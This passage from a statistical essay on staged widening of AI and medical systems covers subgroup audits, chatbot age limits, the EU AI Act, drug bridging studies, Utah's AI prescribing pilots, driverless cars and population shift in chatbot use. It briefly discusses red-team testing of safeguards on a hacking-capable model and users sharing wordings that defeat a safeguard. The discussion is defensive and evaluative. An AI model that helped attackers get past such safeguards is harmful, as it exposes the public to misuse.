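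D is the AUC gap divided by 0.30. M is 1 − e^(−3π), where π is the group's death rate. A group with an AUC gap of 0.10 and a death rate of 10% has a D of 0.33 and an M of 0.26, so it scores about 0.19. The product term raises the score most when disagreement and mortality are both high.

Across the 145 hospitals with at least 50 patients in the test data, the score ranged from 0.032 to 0.394. Adu Bonsu concludes that each hospital should repeat the audit instead of relying on a central one. The advice is sensible, but the range probably overstates how much the models' behaviour varies. Even if the two models were equally accurate, a hospital with a death rate of 30% would score 0.15, and one with a death rate of 5% would score 0.03. Chance also raises the scores of small hospitals, because a sample of 50 patients may include only a few deaths and the score counts a gap in either direction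 as disagreement.

The audit also covered 158 groups of patients that Adu Bonsu had named in advance. A group counted as high priority only if the data showed, after a correction for the number of groups, that its score was above 0.25 and its AUC gap was above 0.05. No group qualified. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over came closest with a score of 0.307, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.218 to 0.397. The ranking was also unstable. The groups' scores in one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.032) with the size of their AUC gaps in another.

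If a group did qualify, Adu Bonsu would have the hospital choose one of three responses according to its tolerance for risk:

- collect more data on the group;
- apply shrinkage, which pulls a small group's noisy estimate towards that of similar groups;
- restrict use of the model until further evaluation.

Shrinkage can improve the estimate, but it doesn't protect patients in the meantime. Restricting the model does, and the restriction can be lifted later, whereas a death that followed from a wrong prediction is permanent. A hospital that pauses a model for cardiac patients goes back to its doctors' usual judgement for them and keeps using the model for everyone else.

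The audit contains better evidence for such a pause than the vulnerability score, because it measures how far predictions fell short of actual deaths rather than how much two models disagree. Among the tenth of cardiac patients whom logistic regression rated most at risk, it predicted that 25.1% would die, and 40.4% did. The random forest predicted 44.6% for its own highest-risk tenth, and 54.3% died. Each tenth contained 339 patients, so chance is unlikely to explain either error. A hospital that used these predictions to decide who needs the closest attention would underestimate the danger to its sickest cardiac patients. Adu Bonsu examined these figures after the cardiac group had stood out, so a hospital should confirm them on its own patients.

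### What excluded users lose

Excluding a group can leave its members worse off than a flawed system would. For the symptom checker's users over 75, the alternative was a telephone service that made more errors. Evaluators should therefore find out what people will use instead before restricting access. In a hospital, the alternative is usually a known standard of care. Someone who loses access to a chatbot may turn to a doctor, a search engine or a less careful chatbot, and the evaluators may never learn which.

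Excluding a group can also stop the flow of data that would show the exclusion was a mistake. This risk depends on the exclusion rule. If the system's true failure rate in a group is 1%, it will almost never fail 14 times in 400 cases, so evaluators who require that much evidence will rarely exclude the group by mistake. If they instead exclude every group that misses certification, they will exclude this one 57% of the time.

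Admitting only groups with proven results would tend to exclude people with unusual combinations of traits, whether or not the system works for them, because their groups are often too small to test reliably. In Adu Bonsu's audit, 75% of the groups defined by a single trait were large enough for a reliable comparison, compared with 31% of groups defined by two traits, such as older cardiac patients, and none of those defined by three.

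Silent testing on the excluded patients solves much of this problem for a predictive system, because the hospital can compare each prediction with what happens. It is less useful for a chatbot, because what a user writes next depends on the chatbot's last reply. Evaluators can ask testers to pose as members of the excluded group, although the testers may not write or react as real members would.

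### The developer's conflict of interest

A developer who holds all the data can use restriction to hide bad results. For example, a system might fail exactly 2% of the time in each of ten groups, so that none should pass. If the developer tests each group on 400 cases at the 5% level, there is a 34% chance that at least one will pass. If the developer then publishes only the passes, readers will see a successful test of a system with a narrow purpose. Requiring the developer to report all ten tests and apply the Holm procedure would reduce the chance of any pass to about 3%.

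Commercial pressure can also favour a wider population, as Gao noted of heart devices. A developer gains most by dropping groups that are small, costly to serve or likely to sue, and by keeping large groups of paying customers even when the system's results for them are doubtful. An outsider who sees only the final list of permitted users can't tell whether safety or revenue determined it.

The remedies resemble those in drug trials. The developer names the groups and the rule for dropping them before testing begins, publishes the result for every group, and leaves the interim decision to a body like a trial's independent data monitoring committee. This works only if the developer can't run a private test first and use the results to choose the groups. Evaluators could prevent this by withholding the final test cases from the developer.

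Trust in the developer is already an issue for products aimed at children. *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the experts think OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before such products "get a pass". *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that chatbot companies need legal duties because voluntary commitments are not enough.

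### Age limits on chatbots

Age limits are the clearest case of chatbot companies restricting a whole group of users. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. The company was facing lawsuits from families and questions from regulators. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes claims that its products contributed to several teenage suicides and encouraged teenagers to be violent towards relatives.

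Unlike an interim analysis, these claims give no failure rate, because nobody has published how many teenagers had similar conversations and came to no harm. They also don't compare teenagers with adults, so they can't show that the risk changes at the legal boundary of 18. The restriction can still be reasonable under the cost formula. When the possible harm is a child's death, H is so large compared with B that even a small probability of danger justifies exclusion, at least until the company has better evidence.

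OpenAI made a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers instead of banning them. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the company was rolling it out in August 2026 to every user under 18 it could detect. This version avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. Koh (2026) writes in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that it also aims to filter out content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders. OpenAI automatically moves registered users to a teen account if its system judges them to be under 18.

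The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of its teen mode. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes the institute's tests of a promised alert to parents. On an account linked to a parent, a tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself, and no alert came. Neither a 30-minute conversation on another account nor an hour of talk about self-harm or about hiding an eating disorder produced one. Some of the other protections worked, but those meant to stop the chatbot from doing children's homework did not. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, also reports that protections did not work as promised.

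A few failures like these can show that a safeguard is unacceptable, but showing that it is acceptable takes hundreds of cases. If the standard allowed the system to miss up to 30% of such conversations, a system that met it would miss three out of three less than 3% of the time. This assumes that the testers made only three attempts and that their conversations resembled those of real teenagers in danger. If they made many more attempts and some did trigger alerts, the evidence would be weaker.

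Fowler concludes that OpenAI should limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teen version. But a ban would depend on the same age detection as the teen version. A teenager whom the system classifies as an adult already gets the adult version, and would still get it under the ban. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) calls knowing which accounts belong to children the "linchpin" of the protections that technology companies are adding.

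A search up to early December 2026 found no published figure for how often OpenAI's system misjudges a user's age, or for how many minors still reach open-ended chat on Character.AI. A hypothetical example shows why it matters both when a system misses minors and when it flags adults. Of 1,000 users, 100 are under 18, and the system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. Ten minors keep the adult version, while 45 adults are moved to the teen version and make up a third of its 135 users. A stricter setting that detects 95% of minors but flags 15% of adults would move five more minors to the teen version, along with 90 more adults.

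A document check could reduce both errors, but users would give up some privacy. Koh argues that governments should make age checks mandatory. Ambrose (2026) disagrees in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective methods carried over from social media, and warns against cutting children off from useful tools. Ambrose instead proposes parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

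Parental controls avoid some of the guesswork about age, since a parent can link a child's account. But the failed alerts were on an account linked to a parent, so a safeguard can fail even when the user is correctly identified. An evaluator would need to measure separately how many members of the group the restriction reaches and how well it protects them. If a system detects 90% of minors and its alert works in half of dangerous conversations, the alert covers only 45% of minors' dangerous conversations, assuming that the two failures are unrelated.

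### How the EU AI Act treats intended users

European law lets a company narrow the use for which it offers an AI system, but then holds the company to that description. The EU AI Act's main testing duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in surgery. The company that develops and markets a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer. *Article 3* of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use". The provider sets this out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

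The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires the data for training and testing to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, including, where applicable, for the groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. The data must also reflect the place and setting of that use. Its text of *Article 13* requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also give its performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

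These duties allow selective reporting, which a developer with a conflict of interest might want. The data have to represent the intended users, so a provider with poor results for one group can remove that group from the intended purpose and then have less of a duty to collect data on it. Neither article requires the provider to publish the results that led to the change.

The Act limits this. It distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. The instructions for a high-risk system must also describe known or foreseeable risks from such misuse. If a provider says a high-risk system is for adults only, but teenagers will predictably use it, the provider must still warn about the risks to them.

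The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule those uses out. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. For instance, a company could not advertise a general chatbot to schools for marking exams and avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding that use in its terms. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

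The duties on data and instructions don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

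The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities among the practices the Act has banned since February 2025. The ban applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk, so a provider can't avoid it by leaving vulnerable people out of the system's intended purpose.

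## When do interim results justify widening the population?

An enrichment trial usually only narrows its population, because it has no data on groups it has not recruited. Staged AI programmes tend to start with a few users or simple tasks and add more as confidence grows, so the first stage provides much less evidence for deciding whether to widen the population.

Suppose the investigators in the invented drug trial had begun with S alone. After 200 patients, the estimated effect is 0.28 SD and z is 2.0. They then open the trial to everyone and enrol 200 more patients from S and 200 from outside it. A combination test can still use the stage 1 result for S, but there is no stage 1 result for patients outside S, so showing that the drug helps them requires a z above 1.96 from the new data alone. Even if the drug helps them as much as it seemed to help S, the trial has only about a 50% chance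 of showing it.

Testing the average effect would not protect the newly added patients. If the drug does nothing for them and the effect in S stays at 0.28 SD, the z-statistic for all 600 patients is still about 2.3, which is high enough to claim a benefit for everyone.

### Evidence about the old group and the new one

An organisation that wants to admit a new group may have tested the system on that group, or may only have noticed that nothing went wrong in the existing one. Results from the existing group are relevant to the extent that the two groups are alike in whatever makes the system fail.

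In another invented example, a medication chatbot has had no failures in 1,000 cases at one clinic. The evaluators want to open it to a second clinic and will tolerate a failure rate of up to 2% there. They run 50 cases at the second clinic and again find no failures. The 95% upper limit is the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. This limit depends on how much weight the evaluators give to the first clinic.

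| Weight given to the first clinic | Effective number of cases | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5.8% |
| Ten old cases count as one new case | 150 | 2.0% |
| Full | 1,050 | 0.3% |

With the one-in-ten weight, the limit is just under the tolerance, so the second clinic passes. But that weight is a judgement about how similar the clinics are. If the chatbot's failure rate at the second clinic is exactly 2%, it will get through 50 cases without a failure 36% of the time, so the evaluators would be accepting a 36% risk of a false certification instead of 5%. Borrowing evidence saves 99 test cases here, but it makes the error rate depend on an assumption that the evaluators can barely check with 50 cases.

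### Taking a drug to a new region

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, and they often used to ask companies to repeat much of their foreign research before selling a drug in a new region. In ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (E5, 1998), regulators and companies agreed on a smaller requirement. The company runs a "bridging study" in the new region to collect enough data to apply the foreign results there. "Ethnic factors" covers genetics and physiology, but also culture and environment, including how doctors practise.

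The foreign evidence must first meet the new region's standards. The company also has to study how the body handles the drug in people like those in the new region, although it can do this abroad. How much more evidence it needs depends largely on whether the drug is "ethnically sensitive". A drug is more likely to be sensitive if the body clears it with an enzyme that varies genetically, or if a small change in dose makes a large difference to the effect.

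| Situation | New data that may be enough |
|---|---|
| The drug is insensitive, and medical practice is similar | No bridging study |
| The drug is sensitive, but the regions are ethnically similar and doctors know related drugs well | No bridging study |
| The drug is sensitive and the regions differ, but practice is similar and the drug class is familiar | A controlled study of a measurable drug effect |
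| The right dose is in doubt, practice differs, the drug class is unfamiliar, or the region has little experience with foreign trials | Usually a controlled clinical trial |

If the bridging study gives similar results, the foreign evidence applies in the new region. If a different dose gives similar results, the foreign evidence will often still apply with the dose adjusted. If the study fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company needs more trials, however good the foreign results were.

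Gefitinib shows why regulators check whether an average result applies to a different population. Far fewer patients in ISEL than in IPASS had the EGFR mutation. Applying the average IPASS result to the ISEL patients would have predicted a gain, but the subgroup results imply a large loss.

Safety can require a separate study. ICH says about 300 patients are generally needed to assess serious events in the 1% range. This agrees with the zero-failure calculation for AI systems, since an event that happens to 1% of patients has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in a study of 300. ICH also suggests that a small safety study could come before the bridging study, to check that serious harm isn't frequent in the new population.

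The eye-disease system that failed in Thai clinics had this kind of problem. The disease was the same, but the lighting and internet connections differed. More stored images from the original setting would not have revealed these differences. By the reasoning in E5, a difference in practice calls for a trial in the new clinics.

### From adults to children

ICH's guideline E11A (2024), which the FDA adopted as final guidance in *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), covers drugs that companies have tested in adults and want to offer to children. The company compares adults and children on the disease, how the drug behaves in the body, and how patients respond to treatment. It writes down what it knows, what it is assuming and what remains uncertain, then plans studies to fill the gaps.

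ICH now treats similarity between adults and children as a continuum, whereas regulators used to treat it as a yes-or-no question. More new data are needed where the uncertainty is greater. These can range from exposure matching, in which researchers find a dose that gives children about the same blood level of the drug as adults, to a randomised trial in children. A company may need no new data, but only in limited circumstances, such as when good clinical information already exists.

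Regulators generally considered it unacceptable to extrapolate safety from adults to children, but ICH now accepts that adult data can help determine how much safety data to collect in children. This is more cautious than using adult data alone to decide whether a drug is safe for them.

The extension can be limited to some children. Many causes of heart failure in adults differ from those in children, so ICH would not treat the whole disease as similar in the two groups. But heart failure due to dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar in both. A company can therefore extrapolate from adults to children with that condition.

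An AI system would need the same kind of argument. Suppose a hospital wants its children's ward to use a model built to predict deterioration in adults. A resting heart rate of 130 is alarming in an adult but normal in a baby, so the model's good record with adults is weak evidence that it will work for babies. It may be stronger evidence for 17-year-olds. The hospital could test the model on both groups without showing staff its predictions, and it could justify requiring fewer new cases from the 17-year-olds if it wrote down its reason before seeing their results.

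### Widening under a plan agreed in advance

American law allows a regulator to approve some changes to an AI medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new submission to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance issued in August 2025, explains how an authorised plan can replace those separate submissions. The plan has three parts:

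- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each one, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The planned changes can include limited changes to a device's use, such as use in a specific subpopulation. Under the December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, however, a major change of intended use ordinarily needs a new submission, and the authorised plan has to include each planned change. The test data should represent the people and settings the device is for, and should generally come from different sites than the training data.

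In an invented example, the FDA has authorised software that detects skin cancer, and the plan allows the manufacturer to add a claim about patients over 75 once it has enough data on them. The protocol requires evidence, at the 5% level, that the software detects more than 85% of cancers in that group. If the manufacturer tests the software on 120 cancers from these patients, it must detect at least 109. A version that truly detects 92% would pass about 75% of the time. Results from younger patients don't count towards the 109.

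If the software detects only 108, the manufacturer can't add the claim under the plan. The FDA gives failure to meet the criteria as an example of a possible deviation, and a significant change made outside the plan will probably need a new submission. Selling a device that deviates from its plan can lead to legal action, including seizure.

This is close to an enrichment rule in reverse, because the group, the test and the threshold are all fixed before the results arrive. However, the manufacturer runs the test itself, and it could retrain the software and try again after a failure. If five successive versions each detect exactly 85% of cancers and the manufacturer tests each on new patients at the full 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 23%. A careful plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or divide the permitted error among them. The old evidence also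 may not apply to a retrained model.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI systems that state rules would otherwise forbid, under agreements that initially last a year. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must both sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, outside clinicians and a working group of the state's medical board review proposals first. The company can propose its own benchmarks, but the two agencies decide which ones go into the agreement.

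Four of the pilots involve prescriptions. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI renew prescriptions a clinician has already written, while Nolla Health issues new ones. August AI's pilot had not begun when *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) appeared in October, so the table covers the other three.

| Pilot | Patients | First stage | Condition for less review |
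|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Utah residents renewing one of nearly 200 common medications | A clinician authorises every renewal | 250 filled prescriptions in the same medication group, good results and the office's approval |
| Legion | Patients renewing maintenance psychiatric drugs | A physician reviews the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy | More than 98% agreement, then more than 99% over the next 1,000 |
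| Nolla | Adults with acne that isn't severe | Physicians approve every prescription for 100 patients | At least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions |

Nolla's pilot began in October 2026. The system looks at photographs of the face and clinical information, and can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. The office excludes under-18s, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and severe cases, among others. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a second stage of 500 patients, in which the system issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards each day, and a third stage, in which physicians review a weekly sample. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) also reports three stages of physician review. In the office's own account, which differs slightly, two physicians check each prescription in the first stage, the later reviews are weekly,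 and the final stage has a monthly sample of at least 10%.

The sizes of the first two stages limit what they can show, even if nothing goes wrong.

| Result | Relevant cases | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 100 patients | 100 | 3.0% |
| No failures in 500 patients | 500 | 0.6% |
| No missed exclusions among 100 applicants, if 5% should be excluded | 5 | 45% |
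| No missed exclusions among 500 applicants, if 5% should be excluded | 25 | 11% |

The first two limits apply to acne patients like those already treated, so they help in deciding whether the system can treat more of them. A 0.6% limit may be acceptable for creams whose side effects are mostly mild. The last two rows concern patients for whom a mistake could be serious, such as someone who is pregnant. The 5% is an assumption, but there will be few of these patients in any case. Finding no missed exclusions among 100 applicants would therefore be very weak evidence that the system reliably turns them away. Nolla could strengthen this evidence cheaply by running the system on several hundred simulated applicants it should turn away.

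"Failure" also needs a definition. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's figure that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. If the agreement rate is 96% and every disagreement counts as a failure, the chance of no failures in 100 patients is under 2%. The 95% agreement gate is easier to pass but less informative. A system with a true disagreement rate of 7% would pass it in about 29% of samples of 100 cases.

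The first-stage results also leave out the errors that physicians catch. Suppose the system chooses a wrong treatment for 4% of patients and the reviewing physicians catch nine out of ten of these errors. Then only 0.4% of patients receive a wrong treatment, and there is a 67% chance that none of the first 100 do. Once the system prescribes by itself, about 20 of the next 500 patients will receive a wrong treatment before anybody checks. So the first stage should be judged by what the system recommended before the physicians intervened. Ideally, physicians would also record their own choice before seeing the system's, because people tend to accept a suggestion that looks reasonable.

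With that caution, regulators can learn a good deal about Nolla's next patients from its first ones, because the stages change how much physicians supervise the system but not the kind of patient it treats. If Nolla wanted to treat teenagers, who get acne more than anyone, its record with adults would be only a starting point. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and its partners limits the company to the services in its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment.

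### What changed in the renewal pilot

Doctronic's pilot is the clearest example of regulators asking for evidence about each new group. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Regulators changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group.

The difference is large for less common drugs. A group that made up 4% of renewals would have contributed about ten of the first 250. With no errors in ten cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 26%, compared with 1.2% for no errors in 250. Under the old rule, asthma drugs could in effect have qualified on the record of blood pressure tablets. The new rule doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a group can contain several drugs and one of them may account for most of the 250. The office also took two drugs off the list: butalbital, a sedative used for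 headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

Doctronic's original case for the pilot relied on a different population. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which those two parties and the licensing division signed in October 2025, includes a proposal from Doctronic that cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them. That is a good result, but urgent-care patients have a new complaint, while people renewing a prescription have usually taken the drug for some time. The dangers also differ, because a renewal can go wrong if a patient's kidneys have slowly got worse or another doctor has added a drug that interacts with the first. The 250 supervised renewals were a kind of bridging study for this new task.

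About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Every renewal still needed a clinician's authorisation. The office had received two monthly reports, and rated disagreements between the system and clinicians ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and needed more time before drawing firm conclusions, which is fair given so little data.

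Legion's agreement, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy summarises it, uses stricter numerical gates. To pass the first, the system can have at most four disagreements with physicians in 250 requests. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% would have about a 44% chance of passing. It would then almost certainly fail the second gate, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, but physicians review those requests after the prescriptions have gone out. About 20 patients would therefore receive a renewal that a physician would have questioned. A larger first stage would take more physician time but expose fewer patients to such renewals.

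*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board wanted the Doctronic pilot halted. The office acknowledges that the board raised concerns about supervision and says it has met with the board to work through them. But the board is advisory and the two agencies make the decisions, so the board doesn't have the role of a drug trial's independent data monitoring committee. Companies also supply most of the data, although the office audits the key figures and outside firms review de-identified patient records.

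Federal law is another uncertainty. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in AI renewals. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. If it is, a manufacturer could set out the later stages in a change control plan, and the FDA would check the acceptance criteria as a second regulator.

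Utah's rules for reversing a stage are firmer than those for most AI products. A critical failure or severe injury must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full physician review. It is less certain that anyone will notice a problem. If one prescription in 200 is wrong and physicians check 40 out of 400 in a month, they have only an 18% chance of seeing a wrong one. Complaints from patients and pharmacists will have to reveal some of the errors that physicians miss.

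### Driverless cars

Driverless car companies widen their service by place, time of day and type of road. California's regulators let Cruise do this in steps. In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge passengers for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023, it allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

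The companies had also driven in the daytime before that vote, so the commission had evidence from more than quiet streets at night. But the city's fire department objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews. This was evidence about the wider conditions, and it could not be refuted by a low crash rate per mile. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet.

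The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October. Another car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The department said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension covered the whole driverless service, not just the hours or streets the commission had added, because a car could make the same mistake anywhere.

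Waymo has usually taken a more gradual route into new settings. It sends cars to a new city with trained people behind the wheel, then carries employees without a driver, and later admits the public. It did something similar on motorways, where employees rode in driverless cars for well over a year before it offered motorway rides to the public in November 2025. City driving gives Waymo some evidence about how its cars see and brake. Motorway tests add evidence about a different danger, because a car whose software can't handle a situation can't safely stop in a motorway lane, as it might on a side street.

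These drives resemble a bridging study and have the same difficulty with rare harm. If a certain kind of serious crash would happen once in every million miles in a new city, 100,000 supervised miles have a 90% chance of including none. Deaths are rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles for American drivers, so a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. It can't collect that many in each city before opening there, so it has to rely on evidence from other cities. The case for widening then depends on how similar the roads are and whether the supervised drives included the situations that are new there.

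### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

The first users of Anthropic's strongest models in 2026 could reveal little about the risk from later users, although the release resembles a staged trial. In April, the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because its ability to hack software had increased sharply. These organisations were given the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

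Anthropic chose the first users because they were unlikely to attack anyone. If none of them misused the model, that would show the selection had worked. Their good behavior would provide almost no information about how often the public would try to misuse the model, just as a trial in S alone provides none about patients outside S.

The restricted stage could still help in other ways. It gave defenders time to repair their software, which reduces the harm a later attacker can do. Their work could also show how capable the model was. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Such evidence helps estimate how much damage an attacker could do with the model, but not how likely an attacker is to get past the safeguards.

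That required Anthropic to test the safeguards themselves, with people who behaved as attackers would. If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures. A developer therefore has to set the tolerance per attacker rather than per request, and let its testers keep trying for as long as a determined attacker would.

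The selected organisations could have provided better evidence about the opposite error, in which a safeguard sends legitimate requests to the weaker model. This may happen because people who repair software often have to ask the same questions as people who attack it. A trial of the safeguards on the defenders' work would have measured how often it happens to people in their position.

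## What if the users and uses are not fixed in advance?

In the cases so far, a company or a regulator decided when to admit a new group. But who uses an AI system, and what they use it for, can also change while the access rules stay the same. Such a change between testing and later use is called a population shift. It can make a safety claim false even if the system works exactly as it did in the test.

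### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Suppose a chatbot answers health questions. It fails on 0.2% of general questions and on 4% of questions about combining medicines, and the tolerance is 2%. The overall failure rate, R, is the sum over groups of each group's share of use, w, times its failure rate, r:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

| General questions | Questions about combining medicines | Calculation | Overall failure rate |
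|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of use | 10% of use | 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4% | 0.58% |
| 50% of use | 50% of use | 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 4% | 2.1% |

The second mix exceeds the tolerance, although the chatbot handles both kinds of question as well as before. The chatbot would reach the 2% limit once questions about combining medicines made up about 47% of use. The groups here are kinds of question, not kinds of people, because the same person may ask both.

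The chatbot's failure rate on questions about combining medicines was twice the tolerance from the start. It passed under the first mix only because people seldom asked those questions.

### How far the mix moves in practice

ChatGPT, which about 10% of the world's adults had adopted by July 2025, has one of the longest public records of use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations. In about a year, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of all messages. Work-related use also grew, but more slowly, so an evaluator who counted only work conversations would have missed the shift toward non-work use.

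The users also changed. In early 2023, roughly 80% of weekly users had typically male names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the share with typically feminine names was 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

Newer figures show similar shifts in users' language and age. People who mainly use a language other than English now make up more than half of active users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a larger share of messages than a year earlier in nearly every country, with increases of more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia.

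The mix of uses can change quickly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays and notes that more casual users were signing up by February.

The mix of uses even changes within a week. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If a system failed in 1% of work conversations and 3.5% of personal ones, its overall failure rate would be about 1.9% on weekdays and 2.2% at weekends. With a 2% limit, a test that drew its cases only from weekdays would pass the system even though it exceeds the limit at weekends.

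These figures describe use and do not include failure rates. A shift in users matters for safety only if the system works better for some groups than for others, and there is no particular reason to think that a chatbot fails more often for women or for people over 35. A shift in language is more likely to cause problems, as the study of medical answers in Hausa suggests. So is a shift in purpose. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit users wrote less over time about most applications of ChatGPT but more about medical conditions and diagnoses. Forum posts are a poor measure of what people do in private, but a real shift toward medical use would resemble the one in the health example.

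Some evidence also suggests stability. OpenAI reports that users had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up, but this count is cumulative, so it can only rise. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) counted the purposes people pursued in each quarter of their time with a chatbot. Users of Bing Copilot narrowed their range by roughly 10% to 30%. In WildChat, another collection of conversations, the less active users widened theirs and the most active showed no significant change. People don't always widen their range of uses as they gain experience, and much of the change in the overall mix of uses may come from new users.

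### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting, which corrected the accuracy figures in the IDx-DR trial, would replace the old shares of use with the new ones here. This takes little work, because evaluators only need to learn what people are asking and don't have to mark any new answers. But it can fully fix only one of the four problems in this table.

| Problem | Example | Can reweighting repair it? |
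|---|---|---|
| Known groups change in size | More people ask about combining medicines | Yes, if the test recorded the groups and their failure rates still hold |
| New uses appear | People let the chatbot order their medicines | No, because there is no failure rate to reweight |
| People react to the system | Patients stop checking answers with a pharmacist | Only where the reaction changes the sizes of known groups |
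| People look for failures | Someone shares a wording that defeats a safeguard | No, because the failure rate depends on what attackers discover |

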